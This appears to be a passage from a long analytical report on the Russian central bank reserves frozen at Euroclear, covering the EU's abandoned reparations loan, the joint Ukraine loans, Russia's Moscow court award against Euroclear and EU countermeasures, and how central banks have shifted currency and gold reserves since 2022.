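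If Russia paid €100 billion in reparations, the money would pass from Ukraine to the Commission, then to Euroclear and back to Russia. Russia would have paid for the damage with its frozen reserves. If it paid nothing, Ukraine would owe nothing, unless it broke political or rule-of-law conditions attached to the loan.

The financial risk for EU governments came from a third possibility, in which the freeze ended before Russia had paid.

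| Outcome | Ukraine | EU and governments that gave guarantees | Russian central bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia pays €100bn or more, and the EU lifts the freeze | Repays €100bn | Pass the money on to Euroclear | Recovers €100bn |
| Russia pays nothing, and the freeze continues | Repays nothing | Owe Euroclear €100bn but need not pay it yet | Keeps a claim it cannot use |
| The freeze ends without reparations | Repays nothing | Must find €100bn themselves | Recovers €100bn |

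Under the six-month rule, one government could have caused the last of these outcomes by refusing to renew the sanctions, leaving the others to pay. The indefinite freeze therefore had to come before the loan.

The plan would also have affected the $50 billion in G7 loans, which the lenders expected to recover from Euroclear's interest income. Under the September proposal, Euroclear would have exchanged cash for zero-coupon securities, which pay no regular interest. Unless the EU sold them at a discount, that cash would have stopped producing this income.

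Britain planned a similar loan from about £8 billion of the Russian central bank's cash, half of what Zelikow had estimated the bank held in Britain. The British government would have borrowed the cash without interest, backed it with its own debt and lent it to Ukraine.

### Why supporters denied that it was confiscation

Supporters argued that the loan would not transfer anything the Russian central bank owned, because the bank owned only a claim on Euroclear, not the cash. The preamble to Regulation 2025/2600 already made this distinction, stating that the ban does not affect ownership of the bank's claim but that the cash balances "do not constitute sovereign assets".

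*Ukraine Reparations Loan* describes the plan as an exchange of cash for bonds. In 2022 Euroclear had mostly held government bonds for Russia, and after the exchange it would again have held government debt instead of cash. Russia's central bank could have lost money only if the EU had defaulted. The Commission also considered the plan lawful, as did the economist Paul De Grauwe, the international lawyer Pierre Klein and four others in a supporting opinion.

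The argument is right about who owns what, and the loan would have fit the rules on countermeasures better than outright confiscation, because the EU would have kept an obligation to replace the cash and could still have restored Russia's position. But the loan would have made the EU much less willing to do so. Russia's claim would have stayed on Euroclear's books, and the governments that decided when it could be paid might have had to raise up to €210 billion from their own taxpayers to cover it. Without the loan, they can lift the freeze and let Euroclear pay out money it already has.

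### Belgium's fear of paying alone

Euroclear's debt to the central bank would have remained in Belgium after the cash went to Ukraine. The Belgian government feared that a court or arbitral tribunal might order repayment, and that Euroclear or the Belgian state would then have to find the money. The €176 billion equalled more than a quarter of Belgium's annual economic output.

*Ukraine Reparations Loan* answers that Russia could already sue over the freeze, and that lending the cash would cause no new loss for which Russia could seek compensation, because it would not prolong the freeze or reduce the central bank's claim. The paper also rates the existing legal risk as low, partly because EU courts would not enforce Russian judgments and no international court has jurisdiction.

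This is a good answer to how much Russia could claim, but Belgium also had to ask who would have the cash to pay. Euroclear could meet an order from its deposits if there were no loan, but with the loan it would have had to exchange securities for cash at short notice and depend on the EU or other governments to provide it. Even a small chance of such an order could worry Belgium, which might have had to pay alone.

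The Commission offered three levels of protection: voluntary guarantees from member states, a further guarantee from the EU budget and, as a last resort, the Commission's own debt securities. The budget guarantee needed the consent of all 27 governments and the European Parliament. Without that guarantee, the Commission could borrow only as much cash as the voluntary guarantees covered.

The rating agency Fitch had said that the loan would not affect the ratings of Euroclear or Belgium as long as EU members shared the legal and liquidity risks. Supporters cited this as evidence that the plan was safe. It also supported Belgium's demand for guarantees, because Fitch had assumed guarantees that Belgium did not yet have.

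### Why the majority did not overrule Belgium

EU leaders met on 18 December 2025 to decide how to finance Ukraine. Germany had campaigned for the reparations loan, and Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden had backed it in a letter. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta wanted the Commission to look for less risky options, such as joint EU borrowing. On 15 December, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had said that Article 122 allowed a decision by qualified majority, and that the EU could not reach the unanimity the alternatives required.

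Belgium had no formal veto over the core of the plan. To block a qualified majority, opponents need either 13 governments or at least four that represent more than 35 percent of the EU's population. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta represent about 17 percent. With Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, which also had reservations about financing Ukraine, the figure would have been about 23 percent.

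The EU could have voted to order Euroclear to hand over its cash, but it could not have obtained governments' guarantees by a vote. According to Leichsenring and Popp, the plan failed mainly because of the liability risks and the size of those guarantees. Leaders also normally decide such questions by consensus. Overruling Belgium would have imposed a possible debt of more than €100 billion on a member state that had voted for the freeze and whose support they needed to maintain it.

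The EU could bypass Hungary and Slovakia because they could obstruct the freeze only with their votes, which Article 122 made unnecessary. It could not bypass Belgium, because Belgium's influence came from the debt in Brussels, which remained however the Council voted. The other governments could have removed that obstacle by accepting the whole risk, but they were unwilling to.

### The €90 billion loan

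The leaders instead agreed on an interest-free loan of €90 billion for 2026 and 2027, which the EU would fund by borrowing from investors. This was one of the alternatives Merz had thought impossible. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia did not take part, which removed much of their reason to veto it.

The EU adopted the loan in February 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes €45 billion Ukraine loan for 2027 amid war demands* (2026). УНН's *Євросоюз на саміті ухвалив висновки щодо України* (2026) reported that in June leaders still expected the first payment by the end of that month.

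As under the abandoned plan, Ukraine repays only if Russia pays reparations. If Russia never does, the joint loan costs EU governments more than the abandoned plan would have. The reparations loan would have cost them little as long as the freeze lasted, since Euroclear could not have demanded cash to pay the central bank. The joint loan is funded by EU bonds, and investors who buy them expect interest and repayment on fixed dates. At 3 percent, the interest on €90 billion would be €2.7 billion a year. But the joint loan leaves Euroclear with enough cash to pay Russia if the freeze ends.

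Leichsenring and Popp write that the frozen assets secure the joint loan. This security is weaker than a mortgage because Regulation 2025/2600 gives the EU no right to sell or keep the Russian central bank's claim. Russia cannot recover the assets until it has paid reparations, which Ukraine can use to repay the EU. To take the assets, the EU would need another decision, and that would reopen the dispute over confiscation.

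### The renewed push of August 2026

The loan was supposed to cover two-thirds of Ukraine's needs, and countries outside the EU were to cover the rest. By the summer of 2026 Ukraine was worried that the loan would run out before those countries' contributions arrived. The Ukrainian government raised the question of the frozen assets again when Maxime Prévot, the Belgian foreign minister, visited Kyiv in August. On 24 August a senior EU official said that member states did not want to reopen it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU* (2026).

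Three days later the governments of Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked the EU to do that. In a letter to Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, they argued that using the assets could make Russia pay "without delay" and reduce the burden on European taxpayers. Belgium resisted at once, according to Euronews' *Belgium pushes back against new attempt to use Russian assets* (2026). By September Germany was leading the group and the Commission had resumed work on the options, according to press reports cited in The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026).

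Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, a former German defence minister, and Nathalie Loiseau, a French member of the European Parliament, proposed a separate EU body that would take over the Russian funds from Euroclear. Some officials thought this could protect Belgium from legal claims. The idea resembles Zelikow's international trust, but the EU alone would control the new body.

Moving the cash would be easier than relieving Euroclear of its debt to the central bank, which would also be necessary. A debtor normally cannot pass its debt to someone else unless the creditor agrees. The EU could legislate to transfer the debt, but a court elsewhere might still treat Euroclear as the debtor. Regulation 2025/2600 would probably need an amendment too, since it forbids any transfer of the central bank's assets. Belgian officials therefore demanded a "legally watertight solution" covering the liabilities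 of both Euroclear and the Belgian state, as well as the assets.

On the day the press reported its renewed work, the Commission said publicly that the assets were not its focus, according to Euronews' *Russian assets not the focus now, Brussels says as calls grow louder* (2026). In October it was preparing to look for another €70 billion without using them, according to Абрамович in *«Вогнемет» від бельгійського прем’єра*.

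### The second joint loan

On 18 November 2026 the Commission proposed borrowing another €45 billion for Ukraine in 2027, on top of the €45 billion, half of the existing loan, already planned for that year. The new money would provide €20 billion for the economy and €25 billion for the armed forces, covering about two-thirds of a €70 billion gap in Ukraine's finances. The Commission hoped that countries such as Norway, Canada and Australia would provide the rest.

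The proposal would again leave the principal of the frozen assets untouched but use their income to help pay for the loan, according to ABC News' *EU proposes fresh $49 billion loan for Ukraine as war costs mount* (2026). But repaying the G7 loans already takes 95 percent of Euroclear's contribution, which left only about €165 million of the 2025 amount for other uses. At 3 percent, a €45 billion loan would cost €1.35 billion a year in interest. To cover that from the assets' income, the EU would have to repay the G7 loans more slowly or find other money for them.

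Euronews' *Von der Leyen proposes €45bn loan to Ukraine backed by joint debt* (2026) reported that rising borrowing costs would make the new €45 billion loan expensive and politically difficult. If the EU borrowed the full amount, its two joint loans would total €135 billion, about two-thirds of the €204 billion in Russian assets that Euroclear held at the end of September.

Slovakia, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Bulgaria said they did not intend to take part, according to The Irish Times' *Von der Leyen confident all EU members will back €45bn loan* (2026). Merz wanted every member state to contribute "without exception" and threatened to hold up the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034 if they did not. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, suggested that reluctant governments could limit their support to the civilian part.

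Bulgaria accepted this compromise. At a summit on 26 November, 24 of the 27 governments supported the loan, but the leaders agreed on neither the loan nor the budget, according to Times of Oman's *EU divided over 45 billion euro Ukraine loan* (2026). They postponed both to their December summit. Arab News' *EU leaders split over budget spending and a $49 billion loan* (2026) reported that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted an agreement by the end of the year.

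## Russia's lawsuits and its hold on Euroclear's assets in Russia

While EU governments argued over the frozen cash, the Russian central bank went to court to recover it. A Moscow court awarded it about €200 billion from Euroclear, but EU law stops Euroclear from paying. The bank has also asked the EU's courts to annul the freeze. Separately, Russia controls assets that Euroclear's other clients hold in Moscow.

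### The Moscow award

Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in December 2025 in the Moscow Arbitration Court, a state commercial court despite its name. It claimed 18.2 trillion roubles for its frozen money, its securities and lost profit, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Что известно об иске бельгийского депозитария Euroclear к Банку России* (2026). Euroclear held about €193 billion for the bank, so lost profit could only have been a small part of the claim.

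Since 2020, Russian law has let Russian courts hear disputes caused by sanctions even if the contract names a foreign court. The courts also treat a custodian's compliance with EU sanctions as an ordinary breach of contract. Belga reported that Euroclear rated its chances in Russian courts as poor.

The court closed the trial to the public at the central bank's request. On 15 May 2026 a new judge took over the case and granted the claim in full, according to Interfax's *Court upholds Central Bank of Russia's claim for 200 bln euros* (2026). Sergei Savelyev, one of Euroclear's lawyers, said the court had clearly violated the company's right to a fair trial. Kazakov (2026) reported in *Суд отклонил апелляцию Euroclear по делу о взыскании 200 млрд евро* that the damages are in seven currencies. Press reports put the total at between about $230 billion and more than $250 billion, apparently because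 they used different exchange rates.

On 26 May the court allowed the bank to enforce the award without waiting for an appeal. Euroclear contested that order and lost on 8 June, according to Vedomosti's *Суд отклонил жалобу Euroclear на взыскание 200 млрд евро в пользу ЦБ* (2026). It lost its appeal against the award itself on 16 July. On 22 October a third court upheld both earlier rulings, again in a closed session, according to Kommersant's *Суд отклонил жалобу Euroclear на взыскание €200 млрд по иску ЦБ* (2026). Euroclear's only remaining appeal in Russia is to the Supreme Court.

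Euroclear said after the first ruling that its operations and finances were unaffected, according to Meduza's *Euroclear rejects Moscow ruling seeking massive damages, keeps Russian assets frozen* (2026). This is true only as long as other countries' courts do not enforce the award. The award is almost 22 times Euroclear Bank's core capital, which was about €9.2 billion in early 2026, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first quarter ending 31 March 2026* (2026). Euroclear has the cash to pay most of the award, because most of it is for a debt already on Euroclear's books, but the freeze prevents Euroclear from using that cash.

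### Euroclear's suit in Brussels and the EU's new rules

In June 2026 Euroclear sued Russia's central bank in a Brussels commercial court. It argued that the Moscow trial was "fundamentally unfair", that only Belgian courts could decide the dispute and that the bank had broken its contract by suing in Russia (The Moscow Times, *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court*, 2026). The bank's lawyers attended a preliminary hearing on 25 June. The suit is meant to stop Russia from having the award recognised in other countries (Andersen, *Efter Rysslands miljardkrav*, 2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

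Euroclear Bank's published terms do not exclude other courts, which weakens the argument about jurisdiction. Unless the central bank agreed to different terms, suing elsewhere was not in itself a breach.

This also limited the help Euroclear could expect from a rule the EU introduced in April. The rule let European companies obtain an order against a Russian lawsuit that violated a jurisdiction clause, according to EAPIL's *EU Establishes Anti Suit Injunction against Russian Litigation* (2026). On 23 July the EU widened it to cover any Russian case brought "in frustration of the Union's restrictive measures", whatever the contract says about which courts have jurisdiction.

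The wider rule is part of the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026), officially numbered 2026/1848. The regulation changed three articles of the 2014 sanctions regulation that protect EU companies at different stages of a dispute.

| Article | When a company can use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11ca | Before or during a Russian case, or before the claimant enforces the judgment | A court in the EU can order the claimant to drop the case, or not to enforce the judgment in any country |
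| 11a | After a claim outside the EU has caused a loss | The company can sue the claimant or its owners for damages in the EU if it has no effective remedy abroad |
| 11c | When a claimant brings a Russian judgment to the EU | Courts and authorities must refuse to recognise or enforce it |

Article 11c previously covered judgments based on two provisions of Russian procedural law. It now covers decisions under any Russian law, including administrative and bankruptcy decisions, if they concern a transaction affected by the sanctions. EAPIL's *The EU-Russian Legal Battle over Sanctions Continues* (2026) describes this as a shift in focus from a Russian decision's formal basis to its effects. Without the change, a Russian court could have avoided the ban by citing a different law.

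The orders against enforcement abroad are new, according to the law firm Willkie. If the central bank disobeyed one, the Belgian court could order it to pay Euroclear a penalty in proportion to Euroclear's potential loss. For example, if the central bank collected €1 billion from Euroclear in another country, the court could order it to pay a similar amount.

Euroclear would still have to collect the penalty. The central bank's only large asset in Belgium is the frozen balance, which Euroclear owes it. Euroclear could easily deduct the penalty from that balance in its books, but Regulation 2025/2600, which freezes the central bank's assets indefinitely, forbids transfers of them, and the central bank would also claim immunity. For now, a penalty would mainly give Euroclear a counterclaim to use in a final settlement.

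### The central bank's two cases in Luxembourg

In early 2026, the central bank asked the EU's General Court to annul Regulation 2025/2600 (case T-150/26). According to Global Sanctions, the bank argues that the regulation violates its property rights, access to justice and sovereign immunity. It also argues that the Council needed a unanimous vote under Article 215, the EU treaty's article on sanctions.

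The last argument is probably the strongest, although the bank's summary of Article 215 is imprecise. Under that article, the Council adopts a sanctions regulation by qualified majority, but only after a foreign policy decision that normally requires unanimity. The bank is in effect objecting that the EU skipped the unanimous decision by calling the freeze economic policy, and several European lawyers have made the same criticism.

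Even if Russia won, the older sanctions would remain in force, subject to unanimous renewal every six months. No judgment had been reported by early December 2026.

The bank filed its second case on 15 September 2026, against Article 1(28) of Regulation 2026/1848. This provision rewrote Article 11ca and allows the orders against enforcement abroad. The bank called it "a direct attempt to interfere in the ongoing legal proceedings in Belgium", according to Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). It objected in particular to the financial penalties and to the limits on protecting its rights outside the EU.

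The usual remedy in such a case is annulment of the provision. In its statement, the bank did not mention Article 1(27), which bars enforcement of Russian judgments inside the EU. Its choice of target suggests that it thinks it is more likely to collect the award outside the EU.

Private Russian owners have other options. The magazine Profil reported that Belgium's Council of State, its highest administrative court, annulled the treasury's refusal to release assets of Russia's BCS Bank. The court found that the power to decide had been unlawfully delegated to the treasury. The central bank cannot obtain a release this way, because Regulation 2025/2600 allows no exceptions. Wealthy Russians have also sent Belgium nine notices of dispute under old investment treaties, Belga reported. These can lead to arbitration outside the EU's courts, though the EU now lets member states sue for any damages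 that such cases cause them.

### What Russia holds

Euroclear Bank holds Russian securities for its international clients through the National Settlement Depository in Moscow, much as it holds French bonds through Euroclear France. Russia is the custodial jurisdiction for these assets. Press reports in late 2025 valued them at €16 billion to €17 billion, about a twelfth of the amount Russia's central bank won in court in Moscow.

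Russia restricted these assets soon after the EU froze its reserves. From March 2022, it directed interest, dividends and repayments due to investors from "unfriendly" countries into special rouble accounts, from which they could not freely withdraw money. In June 2022 the EU sanctioned the Moscow depository, which cut its link with Euroclear and trapped foreign securities that it held there for Russian investors.

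Many of those investors sued Euroclear in Russia, and courts let them collect from its cash in Moscow. Such cases continue, and in July 2026 a judge awarded $194.2 million to a little-known shell company, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Firm Wins $194M Lawsuit Against Euroclear in Moscow* (2026). Euroclear has set aside €162 million for Russian proceedings other than the central bank's, according to BRF's *Euroclear scheitert mit Revision vor russischer Justiz*.

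When Russia seizes securities, Euroclear's clients bear the loss because the pool they own together shrinks. A seizure of cash, however, can leave Euroclear owing clients money it no longer has. In December 2024 the EU therefore allowed depositories to cover such losses from blocked Russian cash, with their national authority's permission. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Euroclear would pay about €3 billion to clients whose cash Russia had seized. The money came from about €10 billion of blocked cash belonging to sanctioned Russian investors, not from the central bank's balance.

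Russian claimants had taken cash from Euroclear's international clients, who were then compensated with other Russians' money in Brussels. This made the seizures much less useful to Russia as a threat. But only about €7 billion of that money would remain, less than half of what Euroclear's clients have in Moscow. If Russia took everything they have there, the clients would have to absorb most of the loss, unless the EU let Euroclear use the central bank's cash or found money elsewhere.

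The central bank could also use its award to take the assets in Moscow. Suppose it collected €16 billion there while Euroclear still owed it €193 billion in Belgium. If the EU later lifted the freeze, Euroclear could claim the €16 billion back as damages under Article 11a and try to pay only €177 billion. Russia would then have gained only earlier access to part of its money. The seizure would be a real gain only if Russia never expected to recover the rest, as Zelikow believes.

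### Could a court in a third country enforce the award?

The order for immediate enforcement raised fears that Russia would pursue Euroclear's assets outside Europe, The Moscow Times reported. No foreign court was reported to have recognised the award by early December 2026.

Kazakhstan's law may be the most favourable to Russia. Both countries belong to a 1992 agreement under which former Soviet republics enforce each other's commercial judgments, with few grounds for refusal. China's 1992 treaty with Russia also provides for the recognition of civil judgments, but Chinese courts can refuse if a judgment would harm China's sovereignty or public interest. Courts in the Gulf states generally consider whether the foreign court had jurisdiction, whether both sides had a fair hearing and whether the result conflicts with local public policy. Euroclear could argue that the secret trial and the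 last-minute change of judge denied it a fair hearing.

Even if a court recognised the award, it would have to find something to seize. Most of what Euroclear holds abroad is its clients' securities, kept in shared accounts. These clients include central banks and investment firms from many countries, perhaps including the country whose court was asked to seize the securities. Euroclear's cash at foreign banks is more exposed because it legally belongs to Euroclear. The company can reduce that risk by keeping less cash in countries where it expects a claim.

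In April 2026 the EU also created a list of people and organisations linked to enforcing such judgments, and EU companies may not do business with anyone on it, according to Chambers' *EU's 20th sanctions package*. A large bank in Dubai or Hong Kong would lose more from being on that list than from refusing to help Russia.

Russia is therefore unlikely to collect more than a small part of the €200 billion award abroad. But a seizure of even a few billion euros would consume much of Euroclear's capital, and a smaller one could make clients doubt that their assets were safe with it. Kazakhstan is, on legal grounds, the most likely place for Russia to succeed first, but China and the Gulf probably have more to seize because their financial markets are larger.

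### How far retaliation deterred the EU

Despite Russian threats, the EU took the proceeds from the frozen reserves in 2024 and made the freeze indefinite in December 2025. The EU tightened its rules after the Moscow award in May 2026, and in August four governments still asked it to look again at using the principal.

The argument that Russian retaliation works as a deterrent rests on the EU's abandoned plan for a reparations loan. Russia's central bank announced its lawsuit only days before EU leaders dropped the plan, and Belgium had wanted other governments to share the risks, including retaliation. Valérie Urbain, Euroclear's chief executive, welcomed the decision to borrow €90 billion instead, according to Belga's *Interest income on frozen Russian assets at Euroclear falls*.

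But Belgium had been demanding guarantees before the lawsuit, mainly to cover the cash that would have gone to Ukraine, so the timing is weak evidence that the lawsuit stopped the loan. Euroclear's €16 billion to €17 billion in Moscow was a much smaller risk, which the other governments could have covered if they had agreed on the rest. Russia's retaliation made the guarantees more expensive, but the loan would probably have failed anyway.

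Russia can retaliate against other European companies too. A July 2026 law lets Russian claimants ask a court to cancel foreign investors' rights to buy back businesses they sold when they left Russia. EAPIL notes that merely complying with sanctions can count as an "unfriendly action" under this law. Each company that loses its assets this way has less reason to lobby its government for restraint, which reduces Russia's leverage. The EU is reducing it further by advising companies to close their remaining businesses in Russia.

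## How other states changed their reserves after 2022

A common objection to using custodial power is that depositors will take their money elsewhere. Newcomb raised it in 1989 over Vietnam's assets, and Euroclear has raised it over Russia's. The freeze of February 2022 partly tests this, because it showed every central bank that the G7 and the EU would block reserves on a very large scale. More than four years later, most of the world's currency reserves were still in Western currencies. But central banks had bought a lot of gold, and some had moved their gold home.

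### The dollar and the euro

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes only combined totals for the currencies that governments hold, so outsiders cannot see which countries changed their reserves. Reserves excluding gold totaled $13.22 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar's Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). The shares below are the IMF's, as reported in ПРАЙМ's *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до 20,6%* (2026). ПРАЙМ reversed the two yuan figures, and the table swaps them back so that the columns add up.

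| Currency | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 57.18% | 56.70% |
| Euro | 20.04% | 20.60% |
| Yen | 5.43% | 4.96% |
| Pound | 4.41% | 4.57% |
| Canadian dollar | 2.48% | 2.47% |
| Australian dollar | 2.11% | 2.25% |
| Yuan | 1.98% | 2.11% |
| Swiss franc | 0.24% | 0.27% |
| Others | 6.12% | 6.06% |

The euro's rise is hard to reconcile with the prediction. Six months after the EU made its freeze indefinite and debated lending the cash to Ukraine, the euro's share of reserves was the highest since 2014. The IMF attributed the increase of 0.56 percentage points, or about $74 billion, mainly to active purchases rather than exchange rates.

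Exchange rates explain many other changes in these figures. The dollar's share fell from 57.79 to 56.32 percent in the second quarter of 2025, but the IMF's *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (2025) concluded that it had hardly changed after correcting for exchange rates. The dollar lost 7.9 percent against the euro that quarter. Such movements can lower the dollar's share even if central banks sell no dollars. For example, if they had begun the quarter with $57.79 in dollars and $42.21 in other currencies, and the other currencies had gained 6.2 percent against the dollar, those currencies would have been worth $44.83 and the dollar's share would have fallen to about 56.3 percent without any trading.

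Over a longer period, the shift away from Western currencies is small but no longer negligible. The Kyiv School of Economics report *Implications of the Confiscation of Russian Sovereign Assets* (Hilgenstock, Risinger and colleagues, 2025) puts the combined share of reserves in G7 currencies, the Australian dollar and the Swiss franc at 94.1 percent in mid-2021 and 93.7 percent in 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, the combined share was 91.8 percent. Some of the fall may come from a change in measurement, because the earlier figures cover only reserves whose currency governments had disclosed. The yuan did not gain from the shift, as its share was lower in 2026 than at the end of 2021, when it was about 2.8 percent.

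Central banks say they plan larger changes to their reserves than they have made so far. *For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars* (Mann, 2026) reported on a survey of 90 central banks and wealth funds by OMFIF, a think tank for central banks. For the first time in the survey, more respondents planned to reduce their dollar holdings over the next decade than to increase them. *Working group minutes* (Hinge, 2026) described a "cautious exit from dollars" in November 2026, when central banks were considering gold, emerging-market assets and shares as alternatives.

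These plans to hold fewer dollars are weak evidence that the freeze influenced reserve managers, who could also want fewer dollars because of American debt, inflation or trade policy. If fear of a freeze were the main reason, the euro would have been a strange choice, because the EU also froze Russian reserves.

### Custodians and state investors outside the reserves

The IMF's figures also don't show which custodian holds the reserves, so a central bank can move its dollar bonds from New York to Brussels without changing the dollar's share. China has done something like this, according to *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations paper by the economists Brad Setser and Alex Etra. Its reserve agency has shifted funds out of American custodians, and its bonds increasingly appear in American statistics as the property of a private holder in a European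 financial centre. This makes it harder for the United States to block the bonds on its own, but it also gives a European government power over them.

Setser and Etra argue that official reserves don't show how governments' foreign holdings have changed, since both the total and the dollar part have stayed fairly stable for ten years. Governments have instead accumulated foreign assets in state banks and pension funds. China reports that its banks hold $3.3 trillion of foreign assets, about as much as its central bank does. Its state commercial banks keep roughly 70 percent of their offshore foreign currency assets in dollars, compared with 55 percent for the official reserves in 2019, the last year China disclosed the figure. The foreign portfolio of Japan's public pension fund grew from about $400 billion in 2014 to about $1 trillion in early 2026.

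State-controlled money in other countries' financial systems has grown, but much of the growth has been in assets that international law protects less well, because the strong immunity of central bank property does not cover bonds held by a commercial bank. A government that mainly feared confiscation would be unlikely to choose this arrangement unless it thought that spreading assets across several banks made them harder to find and politically harder to freeze.

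### Gold: the price and the tonnes

By July 2026 central banks' gold was worth more than their US government bonds, according to Varghese's *US dollar loosens grip on central bank reserves worldwide*. Most of this change came from the price of gold, which rose from about $1,800 an ounce at the end of 2021 to about $4,000 in mid-2026. A central bank that started with $80 billion in currencies and $20 billion in gold, and neither bought nor sold any of either, would have ended with about $44 billion in gold. Gold's share of its reserves would have risen from 20 to about 36 percent.

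Central banks also bought more gold. The World Gold Council, an association of mining companies, estimates that they bought more than 1,000 tonnes in each year from 2022 to 2024, about twice the annual average of the previous decade, and around 860 tonnes in 2025. A thousand tonnes cost about $64 billion at $2,000 an ounce, or half a percent of the world's currency reserves. If central banks bought that much each year at that price, they would need about 20 years to move a tenth of their currency reserves into gold.

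Poland reported the largest gold purchases in 2024 and 2025. It belongs to the EU and NATO, and it campaigned for using Russia's reserves, so it had little reason to fear a Western freeze. China, Turkey and India also bought large amounts after 2022, and China in particular has to consider what the G7 would do in a war over Taiwan. The full list of buyers is unknown because central banks do not report all their purchases.

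*Gold as International Reserves* (2023), by Serkan Arslanalp, Barry Eichengreen and Chima Simpson-Bell, is the best-known study of the link between gold reserves and sanctions. They compared gold's share of reserves across countries and years with the financial sanctions that the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan had imposed. The share tended to rise in countries under sanctions. They found some evidence that it rose more when all four imposed sanctions together, presumably because a country sanctioned by only one could move its reserves into the others' currencies. They also identified 14 countries, all emerging markets, that had bought gold and raised its share of their reserves by at least five percentage points in two decades.

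In a simpler measure of the link, the European Central Bank found in 2025 that five of the ten largest annual increases in gold's share of a country's reserves since 1999 came in the year the country came under sanctions or the year after. The association is strong for sanctioned countries, but it is weaker evidence about the many countries that saw Russia's reserves frozen and were not sanctioned themselves.

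Surveys that include those countries record opinions instead of purchases. Almost 60 percent of respondents told the asset manager Invesco in 2023 that the freeze had made gold more attractive. In the World Gold Council's 2026 survey of 76 central banks, 89 percent expected official gold holdings to rise within a year and 74 percent expected the dollar's share of reserves to be lower in five years, EconoTimes reported. Both questions were about central banks in general, and the Council's members profit when central banks buy gold.

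### Harry Dexter White's memo of 1942

American officials saw a similar movement during the Second World War. In June 1941 the United States froze the assets of much of continental Europe. In February 1942 Harry Dexter White, an assistant to the Treasury secretary, reported "a pronounced shift from dollar deposits to gold" by foreign governments and central banks in the six months after the freeze.

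According to the memo, which Ferrari Minesso and colleagues found in the Treasury secretary's papers, White rejected the usual explanation, that these governments needed gold as reserves. He thought the main reason was a feeling that earmarked gold had a better legal status than a deposit. Earmarked gold is metal that a central bank stores for a foreign client, who owns it outright instead of having a claim on the bank.

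The depositors of 1941 switched to gold but left most of it in American vaults, where the government could block it as easily as a deposit. Holding gold made sense as protection against a bankruptcy or a legal dispute over ownership, but it gave no protection from another freeze. Central banks that bought gold after 2022 had more choice about where to keep it.

### Where central banks keep their gold

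Some states chose to keep gold in their own vaults. In Invesco's survey, 68 percent of central banks kept gold at home, up from 50 percent in 2020. India has moved the most gold. The Reserve Bank of India stored about 296 tonnes at home in March 2022 and about 576 tonnes in September 2025, while its holdings at the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements fell from 454 to 290 tonnes. Purchases account for less than half of the increase at home, and most of the rest came from abroad.

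The World Gold Council's 2025 survey also found that 59 percent of central banks kept at least some gold at home, up from 41 percent a year earlier. An increase this large may partly reflect a change in which banks responded. The Bank of England was still the most widely used location, at 64 percent, even though it had withheld Venezuela's gold from the government in Caracas since 2018. London's advantage is that owners can sell or lend large amounts quickly in its gold market without moving the bars.

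Hong Kong and Singapore are trying to attract business storing some of this gold. Hong Kong's government announced in September 2025 that it wanted vault space for more than 2,000 tonnes within three years. Bloomberg News reported the same month that China's central bank was encouraging friendly countries to buy gold through the Shanghai Gold Exchange and store it in China. Singapore has exempted investment gold from sales tax since 2012 and already has large private vaults.

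A central bank that moves gold to Hong Kong or Singapore changes which government can block access to it. In Hong Kong that government is ultimately China's. Singapore has good relations with both China and the West, but in March 2022 it barred its financial institutions from helping the Russian government and central bank raise money, without waiting for the UN Security Council. Hilgenstock and colleagues also say that some of Russia's immobilised reserves are in Singapore, Switzerland and the United States.

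The safest arrangement for an owner is to store its gold in several countries whose governments are unlikely to act together. For example, gold split between London and Hong Kong would be harder for any one coalition to block, but the owner would have to stay on reasonable terms with both Britain and China.

### A model of what confiscation would cost

Central banks can also impose a cost on Western governments by buying fewer of their bonds, since the governments would then have to offer higher interest rates to attract other buyers. Ferrari Minesso and colleagues built an economic model to estimate this effect. In the November 2024 version, confiscating Russia's reserves raised American bond yields by almost 0.6 percentage points.

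The model has three economies: the one that confiscates, the one that loses its reserves and the rest of the world. Each central bank backs its money with domestic bonds, foreign bonds and gold. Investors accept a lower interest rate on the confiscating country's bonds because those bonds are safe and easy to sell. A confiscation then works as follows:

1. The targeted central bank has less to back its money with, so the money supply shrinks and domestic interest rates rise.
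2. Households there consume less, and the currency loses value.
3. The weaker currency makes the country's exports cheaper, so it sells more abroad. The confiscating country exports less to it.
4. The central bank tries to rebuild its reserves. If it can buy the same foreign bonds again, their yields hardly change. If it cannot, it buys gold, and the confiscating government loses a customer for its debt.

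The yield estimate depends on the fourth step. In the simulation, Russia's central bank is limited for ten years to half its normal foreign reserves. With free access to the bond market, the effects on the confiscating country were small.

The estimate has fallen with each version. A paper from earlier in 2024 put it at 90 basis points, and the May 2025 version put it at almost 25.

| | November 2024 | May 2025 |
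|---|---|---|
| Who confiscates | United States alone | G7 and EU together |
| Their share of world output | 15% | 52% |
| Russia's reserve assets in the model | 80% US bonds, 20% gold | 55% G7 bonds, 25% domestic bonds, 20% gold |
| Rise in yields | Almost 60 basis points | Almost 25 basis points |
| Government debt affected | $26.5 trillion | Almost $58 trillion |
| Extra interest per year | Almost $160 billion | Almost $150 billion |

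The 60-point figure rests on an assumption that was wrong for Russia, whose foreign reserves were mostly in euros and other non-dollar currencies. In *Discussion of "Seizing central bank assets?"*, Ellison, an economist at Oxford, pointed out that Russian residents' holdings of US government bonds had fallen from $10 billion in January 2020 to $46 million in April 2024. That left little Russian demand for the United States to lose. Ellison also expected any effect through trade to be small, because Russia supplied about 0.16 percent of American imports.

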